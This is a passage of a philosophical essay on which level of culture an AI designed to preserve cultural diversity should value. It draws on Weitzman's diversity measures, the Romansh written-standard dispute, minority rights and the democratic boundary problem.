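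Like any goal based only on variety, the measure also gives no weight to which cultures survive. If two cultures swapped their population shares and their similarities to every other culture, the score would be the same.

### Spending a limited budget

The economist Martin Weitzman developed a different measure, and then a method for deciding which species to protect when there isn't enough money for all of them. Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, starts with the distance between each pair of things in a collection. The diversity V of a collection S is

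V(S) = max [V(S without i) + d(i, S without i)]

where d is the distance from i to its closest relative among the others, and the maximum is over every choice of i.

Suppose the collection consists of Puter, Vallader and an unrelated language. Puter and Vallader are 1 apart, the unrelated language is 9 from each, and any language alone is worth 9. If we start with Vallader, we get 9. The unrelated language then adds 9 and Puter adds 1, for a total of 19.

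*What to Preserve?* (Weitzman, 1993) explains that this number is also the total length of the branches in a family tree. Here the two idioms share a branch of length 8 and each have a twig of length 1, while the unrelated language has a branch of length 9. If Puter disappears, only its twig is lost. If both idioms disappear, the shared branch is lost too, and the total loss is 10.

This avoids double counting because the shared branch, which represents what both idioms have in common, counts once however many idioms there are. The one-point scheme is the same calculation for a tree in which every nation, region and village has a branch of length 1. It was reasonable to add up the levels, but the branch lengths should have depended on real differences. Splitting a village into identical halves would then add nothing.

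Weitzman's measure also never rises when a culture disappears. If we define distance as one minus similarity and give a single place a score of 1, Scuol, Surselva and the Prättigau score 2.5 together and 2 without Scuol. But the measure doesn't account for population, so a culture with 30 members contributes as much as an equally distinctive one with 30 million.

To rank conservation projects, Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, uses the formula

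R = (D + U) × ΔP / C

D is how distinctive the species is, U is its value to people apart from diversity, ΔP is how much the project improves the species' chance of survival, and C is the project's cost. Projects with a higher R come first.

Suppose Vallader has a 90% chance of surviving, while Puter and the unrelated language have 50% each, and these chances are independent. A project can raise any of these chances by 10 percentage points. Vallader's distinctiveness is its own twig plus half the shared branch, because Puter, which would also preserve that branch, has a 50% chance of dying out. The table leaves out U.

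| Language | Distinctiveness | Cost (million francs) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vallader | 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Unrelated language | 9 | 4 | 0.225 |
| Puter | 1 + 8 × 0.1 = 1.8 | 1 | 0.18 |

With five million francs, the AI would help Vallader and the unrelated language and leave Puter with nothing. It would help Vallader first, even though Vallader is the safest of the three, because Puter and Vallader have so much in common that the priority is to make sure at least one of them survives.

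Weitzman found the same effect in a study of 15 species of crane. The black crowned crane had a 19% chance of extinction in the wild within 50 years, and the closely related grey crowned crane had a 6% chance. Raising the black's risk to 20% and lowering the grey's to 5% would reduce the chance of losing both from 1.14% to 1%. He concluded that conservation policy, which concentrates on species close to extinction, may be far from the best way to preserve diversity.

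Many people would reject this policy for cultures, because the speakers of Puter deserve help as much as anyone else. The formula can account for this through U. If people's attachment adds 5 points to each language, the scores become 1.0 for Vallader, 0.68 for Puter and 0.35 for the unrelated language, which puts Puter ahead of the unrelated language. Whoever sets U has to decide how much attachment matters compared with variety, because the formula doesn't determine that.

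The method also tends to concentrate spending. *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (Marginal Revolution, 2019) quotes Weitzman's conclusion that the best policy is "extreme", meaning that it spends the budget on making a favoured group of species as safe as possible and leaves the rest at maximum risk. An AI that followed this policy would abandon some cultures.

The AI would also need to know how cultures affect each other. *Conservation priorities when species interact* (Courtois, Figuières and Mulier, 2014) adds such effects to the ranking of species, since saving one species may help or harm another. If a Romansh broadcaster closed because too few people spoke Puter, for example, Vallader speakers would lose it too.

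Weitzman notes that one could measure diversity among individuals, species, communities or ecosystems, but he leaves open which unit is best. His method combines levels once somebody has drawn the tree and measured its branches.

### Treating every level as an agent

Some AI researchers have a different reason for wanting a theory that treats all levels alike. They are interested in agents made up of other agents, such as a company made up of its employees. Jan Kulveit calls this hierarchical agency, and it is a central topic for the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which he co-founded at Charles University in Prague.

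The group points out that game theory describes relations between agents at the same level, such as two companies, but that no equally good mathematics exists for relations between a company and its own staff. Social choice theory shows how to combine individuals' preferences into a collective decision, but it mostly doesn't describe how the collective changes its members in return. The group wants a "vertical game theory" that covers influence in both directions. Such a theory might describe a sect that makes its followers less capable of acting for themselves, or a village and a nation that compete for the loyalty of the same residents.

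Kulveit wants the theory to represent the whole and its parts with the same type of mathematical object. One candidate is active inference, a theory from neuroscience that describes perception and action as ways to reduce the gap between what a mind predicts and what it senses. But he told Filan, in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, that its mathematics isn't fully developed, and compared it to physics in the 1920s.

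Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, prefers the term "coalitional agency", because coalitions usually contain smaller coalitions. For example, Western civilization contains countries, and countries contain provinces. He wants a scale-free theory, in which the same description works at every size. A theory with three layers that did different jobs would be hierarchical but not scale-free.

A toy model from the discussion of Kulveit's idea shows what a formal answer might look like. In it, a choice shows intent if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the single best choice. Suppose two villages each make a decision by tossing a coin. Tossing can be the best choice for a village that believes its neighbour will anticipate and exploit any definite choice. But the two villages taken together have no opponent to outguess, so some definite pair of choices would always serve their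 joint goals at least as well as tossing coins. Each village can therefore count as an agent even though the pair does not. If both villages make definite choices, the pair can count as an agent too.

The model's inventor calls it extremely simplistic, and Kulveit was still looking for a satisfactory theory in 2024. Even a complete theory would only partly help the designer. It could show that Switzerland acts as an agent and that speakers of Vallader, as a group, don't, or describe what it means for a nation to exploit its villages. But a scale-free theory has no preferred level by design, so it wouldn't determine how much the AI should value each one.

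One forum proposal is closer to the designer's problem because it proposes a "multi scale representation of culture". It defines culture as any information process that preserves itself, so nations, individual people and even bacteria count. An AI would help all these cultures negotiate peace, with large groups sometimes protecting individuals from medium-sized ones. If two cultures were incompatible, the AI would look for the smallest change that made them friendlier while keeping them distinct.

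The proposal is appealing because it protects individuals as well as groups, but nobody has turned it into mathematics. To find the smallest change, the AI would need a measure of distance between cultures, which again requires choosing traits and weights. It would also need relative weights for the levels. If each culture got one point, the bacteria in a single human body would count for more than all the people on Earth. Another participant asked whether the AI should also protect societies such as the Aztecs from pressure to give up human sacrifice. Under the proposal, a society may demand that others stop violating people, but someone would still have to define a violation.

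### Uncertainty about the right level

A designer might also give weight to several levels because she doesn't know which one is right. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. Suppose she is 60% confident that only nations matter and 40% confident that only villages do. If she multiplies an outcome's value under each view by her confidence in that view and adds the results, she gets the same kind of sum as a designer who is certain that both levels matter, in a ratio of 60 to 40.

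However, an AI should treat the weights differently depending on whether they express doubt about which level matters or the value of each level. If they express doubt, a good argument for villages should change them, and the AI has a reason to look for such arguments before it does anything irreversible. If they express value, the AI has no reason to wait for further arguments. Suppose the AI saves every nation but loses every village. A designer who values both levels would consider this a partial success. A designer in doubt would consider it either a complete success or a complete failure, and may want to hedge against failure.

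If the weights represent doubt, the designer must also compare what is at stake on each view. Suppose the AI can secure one of five nations, secure ten of 500 villages, or do nothing. The table shows three ways to compare these options, using the same 60% and 40% confidence.

| Assumption | Securing one nation | Securing ten villages |
|---|---|---|
| A nation on the first view is worth as much as a village on the second | 0.6 | 4 |
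| All five nations are worth as much as all 500 villages | 0.12 | 0.008 |
| Each view's values vary equally across the three options | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The first assumption favours the villages because there are more of them to save. The second favours the nation by a factor of 15. Neither assumption provides a way to convert its values into the other's, because under each one, the other level has no value.

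The third assumption resembles a proposal by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord to scale such views so that their values have the same variance. This seems the fairest of the three, because it doesn't favour a view for counting more things. But the result can depend on which options are on the list. If the AI could also secure 100 villages, the values on the second view would be more spread out, and ten villages would count for less.

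The choice matters most when a view has little support but implies a very large number of cultures. There are about 7,000 languages and eight billion people. If a designer were 99% confident that languages were the right unit and 1% confident that every individual was a separate culture, the first assumption would give individuals, in total, more than 11,000 times the weight of languages. An AI that used this sum would in practice follow a view its designer almost entirely rejected.

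Subdividing levels can also distort the designer's confidence. If she spreads it evenly over villages, regions and nations, villages get a third. If she then adds hamlets and valleys, the three smallest levels together get three-fifths, even though she has learned nothing new about which levels matter. To avoid this, she would have to base her confidence on the reasons for valuing each level.

Doubt still supports one policy that doesn't depend on an exact exchange rate. If the AI can keep both Puter and Vallader in use with few resources while people work out whether idioms or languages matter, it should probably do so, since it may be impossible to bring back a lost idiom. But this justifies delay only while people have a realistic chance of learning more. An AI that remained uncertain forever, and kept every culture alive in the meantime, would produce the lock-in that the designer wanted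 to avoid.

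## What should an AI do when saving a culture at one level harms it at another?

An AI that values several levels of culture will sometimes be unable to help one level without harming another. Romansh speakers have argued over such a conflict since 1982, when the Lia Rumantscha, the umbrella organisation of Romansh associations, introduced a common written language called Rumantsch Grischun. Its supporters hoped that a shared standard would keep Romansh as a whole alive, while its opponents, who were defending culture at a more local level, feared that it would kill the five written idioms.

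### The dispute over a common written language

Some idioms have far more speakers than others. The table shows how many people in each idiom's home area reported in the 2000 census that they regularly spoke Romansh.

| Idiom | Regular speakers | Share of the area's population |
|---|---|---|
| Sursilvan | 17,897 | 54.8% |
| Vallader | 6,448 | 79.2% |
| Puter | 5,497 | 30% |
| Surmiran | 3,038 | 44% |
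| Sutsilvan | 1,111 | 15.4% |

Heinrich Schmid, a linguist in Zurich, designed the standard. His essay *Rumantsch Grischun* opens with the poet Paul Valéry's remark that two dangers, order and disorder, constantly threaten the world. Schmid thought five written languages were obviously less than ideal for about 50,000 speakers. For the standard, he chose forms shared by at least two of the three strongest idioms (Sursilvan, Vallader and Surmiran).

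The lack of a shared written form had already kept Romansh off Swiss banknotes. When the Swiss National Bank planned to add the language in 1956, the Lia Rumantscha couldn't agree whether to write "Banca nazionala svizra", as in Sursilvan, or "Banca naziunala svizzra", as in Vallader, so the notes carried the Italian version twice.

The argument became most intense over schools. Each commune in Graubünden chooses its school's language, but the canton supplies the books because Romansh has no commercial textbook publishers, as Mercator Research Centre's *The Romansh language in education in Switzerland* explains. In 2003, the cantonal parliament decided to save money by publishing Romansh schoolbooks only in standard Romansh. Between 2007 and 2010, 40 communes began teaching children to read in the standard.

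Swissinfo's *Romansh speakers rebel against standard language* describes what each side thought was at stake in 2011. A standard language would give young people from Surselva to the Engadine a common written language for the first time. But they might no longer be able to read their own valley's literature, and the written idioms would quite likely disappear. Opponents founded the association Pro Idioms, and many ordinary speakers felt that the standard had no emotional appeal.

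In April 2011, Riein became the first commune to vote to return to its idiom. Later that year, the cantonal parliament allowed schoolbooks in the idioms again, according to Swissinfo's *Romansh dialects carry the day in Graubünden*. Every commune in Surselva that had adopted the standard eventually went back to Sursilvan, and Val Müstair, one of the first to adopt it, went back to Vallader. The Surmiran area kept the standard until 2020, when voters restored Surmiran for children starting school from 2021.

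That left only a few primary schools, in Chur, Trin and Domat/Ems, teaching in the standard. In Trin and Domat/Ems, people speak Sutsilvan but traditionally write Sursilvan, so the standard didn't replace a written form of their own speech. Authorities still often use the standard for official texts, but people mostly use the idioms in schools and everyday life, according to Bluewin's *AI program translates all Rhaeto-Romanic language variants* (2026).

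The Centre for Democracy Aarau studied the results for the federal government. Swissinfo reports that the overwhelming majority of those surveyed thought the standard had failed as a bridge between idioms. Speakers preferred German to it, and some teachers had lost knowledge of their idioms. The school experiment was too short to show whether a generation raised on the standard would have felt differently, but a common language can't do much good if people would rather use German.

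### Priority by size

An AI that always gave priority to the larger culture would have supported the standard. The best argument for that priority is that all five idioms would disappear if German replaced Romansh, whereas Romansh can survive the loss of one idiom.

Romansh as a whole also depends on its idioms. People learn an idiom at home and the standard from books, if they learn it at all, so Romansh would soon have no native speakers if parents stopped passing on the idioms. The rule's supporters in Graubünden would also dislike some of its consequences, because the AI would have to favour Switzerland whenever Romansh conflicted with Swiss culture as a whole, and Europe whenever Switzerland conflicted with European culture.

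A rule of favouring the smaller culture would have favoured the idioms. Small cultures usually have less power to defend themselves, which is a good reason to pay them special attention. But a written idiom is itself a standard that covers several ways of speaking. The people of Val Müstair speak a dialect called Jauer, so when their schools returned to Vallader, they were using a written form that doesn't quite match local speech. An AI that followed this rule would have to prefer Jauer to Vallader, then a single village's speech to Jauer, and finally a family's habits to the village's. A small group can also be a ruling elite, so if weakness is what matters, the AI should look for it directly.

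Both rules therefore restate the choice of level. One amounts to choosing the coarsest level and the other to choosing the finest.

### Subsidiarity

Subsidiarity is the principle that a matter belongs to the smallest unit able to handle it adequately. Pope Pius XI set out a well-known version in 1931, and the European Union's treaties and the Swiss constitution now include the principle. Under subsidiarity, unlike priority to the smaller culture, a small unit loses its claim if it can't handle the matter adequately.

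A commune can choose a school language and hire teachers, but it can hardly produce a full set of textbooks for a few dozen pupils. Under subsidiarity, the commune therefore controls the language, while the canton controls the books. Responsibilities were divided roughly this way in 2003, and the canton's decision about books made the communes' right to choose almost worthless. An AI that followed subsidiarity would have to add that the larger unit must support the smaller one's decision, for example by printing the books it asks for.

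What counts as "adequately" also depends on the task. Scuol can teach its children to read without help, but it can't keep Romansh in use across Graubünden. Pro Idioms could describe the task as schooling and cite subsidiarity, while the Lia Rumantscha could describe it as saving a language and cite the same principle. So an AI can apply the principle without ranking the levels, but only after somebody has described the task, and that description may already favour one level.

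AI can change which units are able to do a task adequately. General AI assistants have worked better in the standard than in the idioms, so for a while the technology favoured the larger level by default. *Expanding the WMT24++ Benchmark with Rumantsch Grischun, Sursilvan, Sutsilvan, Surmiran, Puter* (2025) introduced a translation test covering the standard and all five idioms. In April 2026, researchers at the University of Zurich released Alas, which Bluewin describes as the first model to support the idioms. In blind comparisons, native speakers rated its translations above those of existing assistants but below those of human translators. If such systems made five sets of schoolbooks cheap to produce, the canton would lose its main reason for the 2003 decision, and subsidiarity would assign more tasks to the valleys.

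The smallest unit can also change. In 2021, a bilingual commune merged with three German-speaking ones to form Muntogna da Schons. The Council of Europe's *Eighth Evaluation Report* notes that the merger agreement kept Romansh as the school language. Without that clause, the German-speaking majority could have abolished Romansh teaching, and an AI that deferred to the smallest unit would have had to accept that decision.

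### Whichever loss is nearer or harder to undo

An AI could help whichever culture is closer to being lost. Romansh as a whole has declined slowly, from 1.1% of the Swiss population in 1910 to 0.5% in 2019, according to House of Switzerland's *Allegra! A look at Romansh, Switzerland's fourth language*. But the written idioms could have disappeared within a generation or two if every school had adopted the standard, so this rule would have favoured them in 2003.

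Giving priority to the loss that is harder to undo might have led to the opposite result. Each Romansh idiom has dictionaries, grammars and a literature, so people could relearn to write it. It is much harder to restore a spoken language after parents have stopped passing it on, which is a reason to put Romansh as a whole first.

To combine nearness and irreversibility, the AI could estimate each culture's chance of surviving the next century. Suppose Romansh has a 60% chance if schools don't use the standard, and a given idiom has a 90% chance if Romansh survives. If schools do use the standard, the figures are 70% and 40%. Using it raises Romansh's chance by 10 percentage points but lowers the idiom's overall chance from 54% to 28%. The AI can't tell whether this is better overall unless somebody decides how much each level matters.

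But suppose that many speakers respond to the standard by turning to German, as the Aarau study suggests they might, and Romansh's chance falls to 50%. The idiom's overall chance is then only 20%. The standard is worse at both levels, so the AI can reject it without ranking the levels. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that an AI should find out whether the levels conflict before it looks for a rule to settle the conflict.

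If the two levels do conflict, the AI has a good reason to try the riskier policy on a small scale first. The canton started with volunteer communes, which made the policy fairly easy to reverse. Reversing it was harder for the children, because from December 2011 a commune could return to its idiom only with a new first-grade class. Pupils who had learned to read in the standard had to continue with it.

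### Consent of the people most affected

Opponents challenged this transition rule in court. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court (2013) held that the rule didn't infringe freedom of language, which protects a person's right to speak the standard or an idiom. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court (2014) later found that the rule didn't violate the communes' autonomy either. In the 2013 ruling, the court added that the constitution leaves open which of the two "Romansh" means, so an AI could not have found the right level in the law. Swissinfo's *Minority languages still under threat* lists a similarly open recommendation, that introducing the standard in schools should help to protect the language.

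An AI could instead follow the people most affected, but people disagree about who they are. In a cantonal referendum in 2001, 65% of voters accepted the standard as the canton's only official form of Romansh. Critics calculated that in communes where at least 30% of people spoke Romansh, 51% had voted against it. According to About Switzerland's *Allegra! A look at Romansh, Switzerland's fourth language*, almost 40% of Romansh speakers live outside the canton. They have no vote there, although a common language might be especially useful to people from different valleys who meet in Zurich. The children who would have to learn the standard couldn't vote either.

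One commune's decision also affects the others. A standard meant to connect Scuol and Surselva is useless if only Scuol adopts it, so each commune that leaves makes the standard less useful to those that stay. Villagers are the people most affected if the issue is their school, but only a few of the people affected if the issue is communication among all Romansh speakers. The AI would have to know which level was at issue before it could apply the rule.

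Refusal is more informative, because forcing a language on people who keep voting against it is unlikely to save their culture at any level.

### Giving each level its own matters

Romansh speakers have mostly settled on a compromise. Schools teach in the idioms, and the authorities use the standard for texts meant for the whole Romansh-speaking area. A person in Scuol can write in Vallader to the federal administration and receive a reply in the standard. The Lia Rumantscha now supports this compromise.

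An AI could promote such an arrangement without deciding whether Vallader or Romansh matters more. It would only need to find matters that can be handled separately, such as schools and government forms. But a banknote has room for only one Romansh text. When the bank tried again in the 1970s, it wrote its name in a compromise between Sursilvan and Vallader and printed the numbers in Surmiran, which included three idioms and left out two.

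A compromise also needs protection from whoever controls the money. In 1996, the cantonal government decided that schools would keep the idioms and children would learn only to understand the standard. Most people on both sides accepted this, but the 2003 savings programme overturned it. A compromise also covers only the levels that somebody recognizes. Jauer has no schoolbooks under the present arrangement because nobody counted it among the varieties that the compromise had to cover.

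### Minorities inside minorities

Conflicts between levels become more serious when a group that deserves protection mistreats some of its own members. The legal philosopher Leslie Green argued in *Internal Minorities and Their Rights* (1994) that if minorities have rights against the majority, internal minorities (smaller groups within a minority) have rights against that minority too. If Romansh speakers deserve protection because German speakers can outvote them, Puter speakers deserve protection from other Romansh speakers for the same reason.

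A minority's leaders could reply that their group is struggling to survive and can't withstand as much dissent as a secure majority can. That may justify asking members for some sacrifices. But a weak group can still have a lot of power over its own members, who are then vulnerable to both their leaders and the majority.

Preserving a culture can put many of its members at risk. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999) that cultures are largely concerned with marriage, children and the home, so special rights for a group often strengthen men's control over women. She thought that women in a strongly patriarchal minority might be better off if their culture died out or, preferably, reformed itself. Critics such as Azizah al-Hibri and Bonnie Honig replied that Okin judged unfamiliar traditions by Western standards and overlooked what women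 value in them. Their reply is strong against letting a culture die out, but weaker against her practical advice to include women, especially young women, in negotiations over group rights. An AI that learned about a culture only from its elders would leave out the young women she wanted included.

Kukathas gives cultures no claims beyond those of their members, and he relies on the right to leave. He considers a state that polices life inside every group more dangerous than the groups themselves, and he accepts that a person may lose a great deal by leaving. Okin answered that girls often receive less schooling and marry earlier than boys, so the people with the most reason to leave may be the least able to. Kukathas can respond that preparing every child to leave would require outsiders to control how each group brings up its children. That danger is real, but an AI could take milder measures,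 such as telling people privately about housing, work and schools elsewhere, and helping those who asked. But an AI whose goal was to keep the culture alive would have a reason to withhold this help, so its designer would have to rank the right to leave above that goal.

The right to leave is a poor way to settle the Romansh dispute. Nearly all Romansh speakers also speak German, so anyone who dislikes the standard form of Romansh can easily leave by switching languages. This limits the power of people who promote the standard, but if enough speakers switch, both Romansh and its idioms disappear.

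Leaving also doesn't help a person who wants to stay. Julia Martinez belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe in New Mexico that admitted the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did. Her children grew up in the Pueblo, but they couldn't vote in tribal elections or inherit her home. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that she couldn't challenge the membership rule in federal court.

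The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar discusses this case in *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001) and proposes dividing authority between the group and the state, so that each controls only part of a disputed matter. In family law, for example, a religious community might decide who is married while the state decides how a divorced couple divides its property. If one authority fails a member, she can turn to the other at points agreed in advance. The group has a reason to treat its members well because it loses authority when they turn to the state.

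Critics doubt that the parts separate so neatly. In the Pueblo, for example, membership determined who could inherit a house. If a woman turns to the state, her neighbours may also regard her as a traitor. Shachar's best answer is that the usual alternative is worse, because it forces a woman to choose between her culture and her rights. Her proposal also improves on a simple compromise between levels by giving individuals a way to change the result. The Romansh pupils who had to continue in standard Romansh had no such option within their own school.

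### A limit that no level may override

Some ways of treating a person seem wrong no matter which culture benefits. In April 1990, the men of the Swiss canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden voted at their traditional open-air assembly to keep women out of cantonal politics. The Federal Supreme Court overruled them that November, and the assembly still meets, now with women taking part. An AI that gave priority to the smaller culture would have sided with the men, and one that followed subsidiarity might have too, since the canton could organise its own votes.

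One objection is that any list of individual rights comes from a particular culture, usually a large liberal one, so the limit would favour that culture. This is a fair criticism of a long list. It is weaker against a short list that rules out killing, imprisoning or forcibly marrying people for the sake of a culture, because the people who appeal to these protections often belong to that culture.

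The limit can't cover every wish, or no community could run a school. The Swiss court's 2013 decision suggests a reasonable boundary, since people may speak whichever form of Romansh they like but can't insist that schools teach in a particular form. An AI could respect such a limit without knowing which level of culture to value. It would still need other rules for the Romansh dispute, because neither side proposed anything the limit would forbid.

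### Conflicts with cross-cutting cultures

Cultures can also overlap without one containing the other. The Shakers, a Christian movement that flourished in nineteenth-century America, were celibate, so they could survive only by bringing in people from outside. A similar movement might have 20,000 members across the Alps and convert a hundred people in Scuol, who then start to worship in German and withdraw from village life. Neither the movement nor Vallader culture is part of the other, so a rule that favours the "higher" or "lower" culture can't be applied.

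If an AI compares cultures by number of members instead, its answer depends on which local culture it considers. The movement is larger than the Vallader community, which has about 6,400 regular speakers in its home area, but smaller than the Romansh community, which has about 40,000. An AI that favors the larger culture should therefore support the same hundred conversions when it compares the movement with Vallader and oppose them when it compares the movement with Romansh. An AI that favors the smaller culture faces the same contradiction in reverse.

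Subsidiarity doesn't help much either, because the smallest unit could be most of the Alps if it has to include everyone concerned, but is a single person if it only has to be able to choose a religion.

Rules based on the risk of loss still work, because they don't require either culture to contain the other. If 2% of the movement's members die each year, it needs 400 converts a year to keep its size. Those converts would barely affect any local culture if they came from a population of two million, but if they were all regular speakers of Vallader, the movement would absorb that whole community in about 16 years. The AI could therefore tell when a threat was serious. It shouldn't respond by controlling who hears the movement's preachers, since a limit that protects individuals would presumably protect their freedom to choose a religion.

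Letting the converts worship as they like while the village keeps its school and language can also work. The conflict largely disappears if the movement holds its services in Vallader. Something like this happened during the Reformation. According to Swissinfo, Bible translators and religious writers used the local form of Romansh from the beginning, and the five written idioms developed from their work. An AI that had protected the Lower Engadine from religious conversion in the sixteenth century might have prevented written Vallader from developing.

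## If the choice is political, who is entitled to make it?

Measurements, algorithms and theories about the value of culture all allow more than one level, so a designer might treat the choice of level as political and put it to a vote. But somebody must first decide who votes, and different electorates would probably choose different levels. Until somebody decides that, the company that builds the AI chooses the level by default.

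### What "political" can mean

People who call a choice political may mean that it has no right answer. Choosing a level would then be like choosing a national flag, where a person who prefers another design isn't making a mistake. The AI would have no reason to research which level is right. A fair vote, a compromise or even a lottery could settle it, and the result should change when people's wishes change.

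People who call the choice political may instead mean that it has a right answer but nobody can establish it, at least for now. A vote then serves as evidence of that answer. *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius, 2004) describes a view of this kind, based on a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If 101 people vote independently between two options and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, the majority is right only 16% of the time. A designer who holds this view should therefore choose voters for their judgment, even if that leaves out some people with a lot at stake. But votes about culture are unlikely to be independent, because people from the same village tend to favour it for the same reasons. The AI should also avoid irreversible steps while the evidence is poor, as with other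 kinds of moral uncertainty.

"Political" can also mean that acting on an answer requires authority, even if somebody knows the answer. Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* separates the question of who should make a decision from how they should make it and what they should decide. In one example, Marc is choosing a charity to give his money to. He can choose badly, since some charities are corrupt, but the choice is still his. Likewise, an AI might correctly work out that idioms matter more than villages and still have no right to reorganise the schools of Graubünden.

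These meanings require different designs. Suppose the AI finds a strong new argument for protecting idioms. If there is no right answer, the argument can only change what people want. If there is a right answer but it's hard to know, the AI should revise its estimate. If the AI lacks the authority to choose, it should present the argument to whoever has that authority and wait for their decision.

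A designer can, and probably should, combine the point about authority with either of the other views. An AI powerful enough to save or abandon cultures would change the lives of people who never agreed to it, even if it chose the correct level.

### Why a vote can't choose its own voters

In 1970, the political scientist Robert Dahl complained that the great philosophers of democracy had almost entirely neglected the question of who makes up "the people". Frederick Whelan later called this the boundary problem. According to *A(nother) democratic case for federalism* (Da Silva, 2024), both men were questioning the assumption that the decision-making unit already exists.

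Suppose the designer wants a vote on which level of culture an AI should protect in Graubünden. The voters could be everyone in Scuol, everyone who speaks Romansh, everyone in the canton or everyone in Switzerland. The designer could hold an earlier vote to choose between these electorates, but choosing the voters for that one would take another vote, and so on without end. Whelan concluded that democracy can't settle who belongs to the group, because the group has to exist before it can vote. Dahl also thought that democratic ideas give no definite answer.

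Northern Ireland shows that this is a practical problem. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, asks who should have approved a treaty to end the conflict there. In 1998, voters in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland held referendums on the Good Friday Agreement, while the British government represented the people of Great Britain. An old-style Unionist and an Irish nationalist could both be sincere democrats and still disagree about who should vote. The Unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone, while the nationalist would call those borders arbitrary, "a kind of international gerrymandering".

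The choice of territory can reverse the result. Imagine a vote on whether Northern Ireland should join the Republic, with one million voters in the north and three million in the south. If 60% of northerners want to stay in the United Kingdom and 80% of southerners want a united Ireland, a northern vote keeps the border. A vote of the whole island removes it, with 70% in favour. (The numbers are invented.)

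### When the voters are one of the options

A vote on levels of culture has a further difficulty, because the options are themselves groups of people. When Stockholm held a referendum on congestion charges, suburban residents who drove into the city had no vote, but whether to include them was a separate question from whether to have the charge. If the people of Scuol vote on whether an AI should protect villages, idioms or nations, the two questions overlap, because the electorate is a village and villages are one of the options.

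Each electorate would tend to pick a level that suits it. Villagers would often choose the village or the idiom. Swiss voters, few of whom speak Romansh, might choose the nation. A vote of all humanity would probably favour widely known units, such as countries, major languages and world religions. But in 1938 about nine in ten Swiss voters agreed to make Romansh a national language, and some villagers care more about Switzerland than about their dialect. Still, a designer who leaves the choice to politics and then holds a national vote has largely chosen the nation.

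Letting every group define itself doesn't avoid the problem. *The boundary problem in democratic theory* (Song, 2012) explains that the economist Joseph Schumpeter took a similar view of democracy, holding that each people must decide for itself whom to include. Dahl objected that the American South would then count as democratic even though it excluded Black people from voting. With cultures, self-definition also produces overlapping claims. If Puter speakers and Romansh speakers both declare themselves the unit that decides, every Puter speaker belongs to both groups.

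### Everyone whom the decision affects

One popular proposal gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Arrhenius supports it with an imaginary American referendum on where to test a nuclear bomb. Voters can choose the Nevada desert, where the fallout would harm Americans, or a site next to the border, where the wind would carry it into Mexico, and they choose the border. If only Americans are entitled to vote, this result is perfectly democratic, which seems absurd. A similar injustice could occur if Ghanaian voters chose the level of culture an AI should value and their choice harmed the Ewe in neighbouring Togo.

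But it's hard to say whom a decision will affect before it is made. The philosopher Robert Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. As Song notes, that would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. Goodin's conclusion seems right for a powerful AI that could help or neglect any culture, and it makes all of humanity the electorate. The regular speakers of Vallader in its home area would then be outnumbered by more than a million to one.

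Some philosophers would give more votes to people with more at stake. To do that here, somebody must measure what each person stands to lose. A Sursilvan speaker would lose part of her own culture with the disappearance of Vallader if her culture is Romansh, but perhaps not if it is her idiom. We therefore can't use this principle to choose the level, because we can't identify the people affected until we have chosen one.

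Arrhenius has a good answer to a simpler objection, Whelan's claim that affected people would have to vote on who is affected. He says who is affected depends on people's interests and what the decision would do to them, and a vote changes neither. He also treats the all-affected principle as an ideal for judging institutions, so it needn't work as a procedure for every decision. Somebody would still need the authority to rule on hard cases. An AI could quickly work out who is affected, but it would then be choosing who votes on what it should value.

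Having an interest in a decision is also different from having a vote on it. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, points out that job candidates have a lot at stake in an appointment but don't sit on the selection committee. They can demand fair consideration. Valentini similarly thinks that affected interests mostly matter to how people decide. This suggests that an AI's designer should consider every culture the AI might harm, but need not give every member of those cultures a vote on every choice.

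### Everyone who must obey it

A narrower proposal gives a say to everyone subject to a decision, meaning everyone who is legally bound by it or can be forced to comply. The usual justification is personal autonomy, since a vote gives people some protection against domination. On this view, the electorate depends on what the AI can do. Nobody has to obey an AI that only offers Romansh lessons, but if it sets the language of every school in Graubünden, pupils, parents and teachers there have a strong claim to a say.

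The principle that people are owed a say in any power they are subject to works better for a powerful AI than for a harmless one, which seems right. But it doesn't always limit the choice to a small group. The philosopher Arash Abizadeh argues that a state's border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so foreigners are owed a say in them too. An AI that could act anywhere might similarly subject everyone to its power.

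Miller adds that the principle determines who should control a body with certain powers over a certain area, but not whether the body should have those powers or cover that area. If a company has already built an AI to manage national cultures, giving every citizen a vote doesn't show that the nation was the right unit.

Being subject to an authority doesn't always entitle someone to a vote either. Valentini's example is a teacher, who has authority over her pupils but doesn't let them set the exam. The children of Scuol would be most subject to an AI that ran their school, and future children would live with the results the longest. Neither group could vote, so others would have to represent them.

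### People with something in common, or the existing state

Another proposal is to let people with shared national, social or cultural ties decide together. This is the least helpful principle for choosing a level of culture, because the designer must already know which ties count. The woman in Scuol shares a language with Catholics in Surselva and a church with German speakers in the Prättigau. Valentini thinks that shared ties don't by themselves entitle anyone to a vote, but that they may indicate that people trust each other enough for democracy to work. Trust matters because a group whose members distrust each other may not accept the result.

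Song would normally let the existing state decide. She argues that democracy requires citizens to have equal rights, a real opportunity to influence decisions, and enough solidarity to listen to each other and accept some losses. A state can protect these rights, and its representatives know whom they answer to. An electorate of all humanity would be too large for individuals to have much influence, and one that changed with every decision would never develop the necessary trust. She also mentions the worry that a world state might impose uniformity, which would be a particularly bad result for an AI meant to protect cultures.

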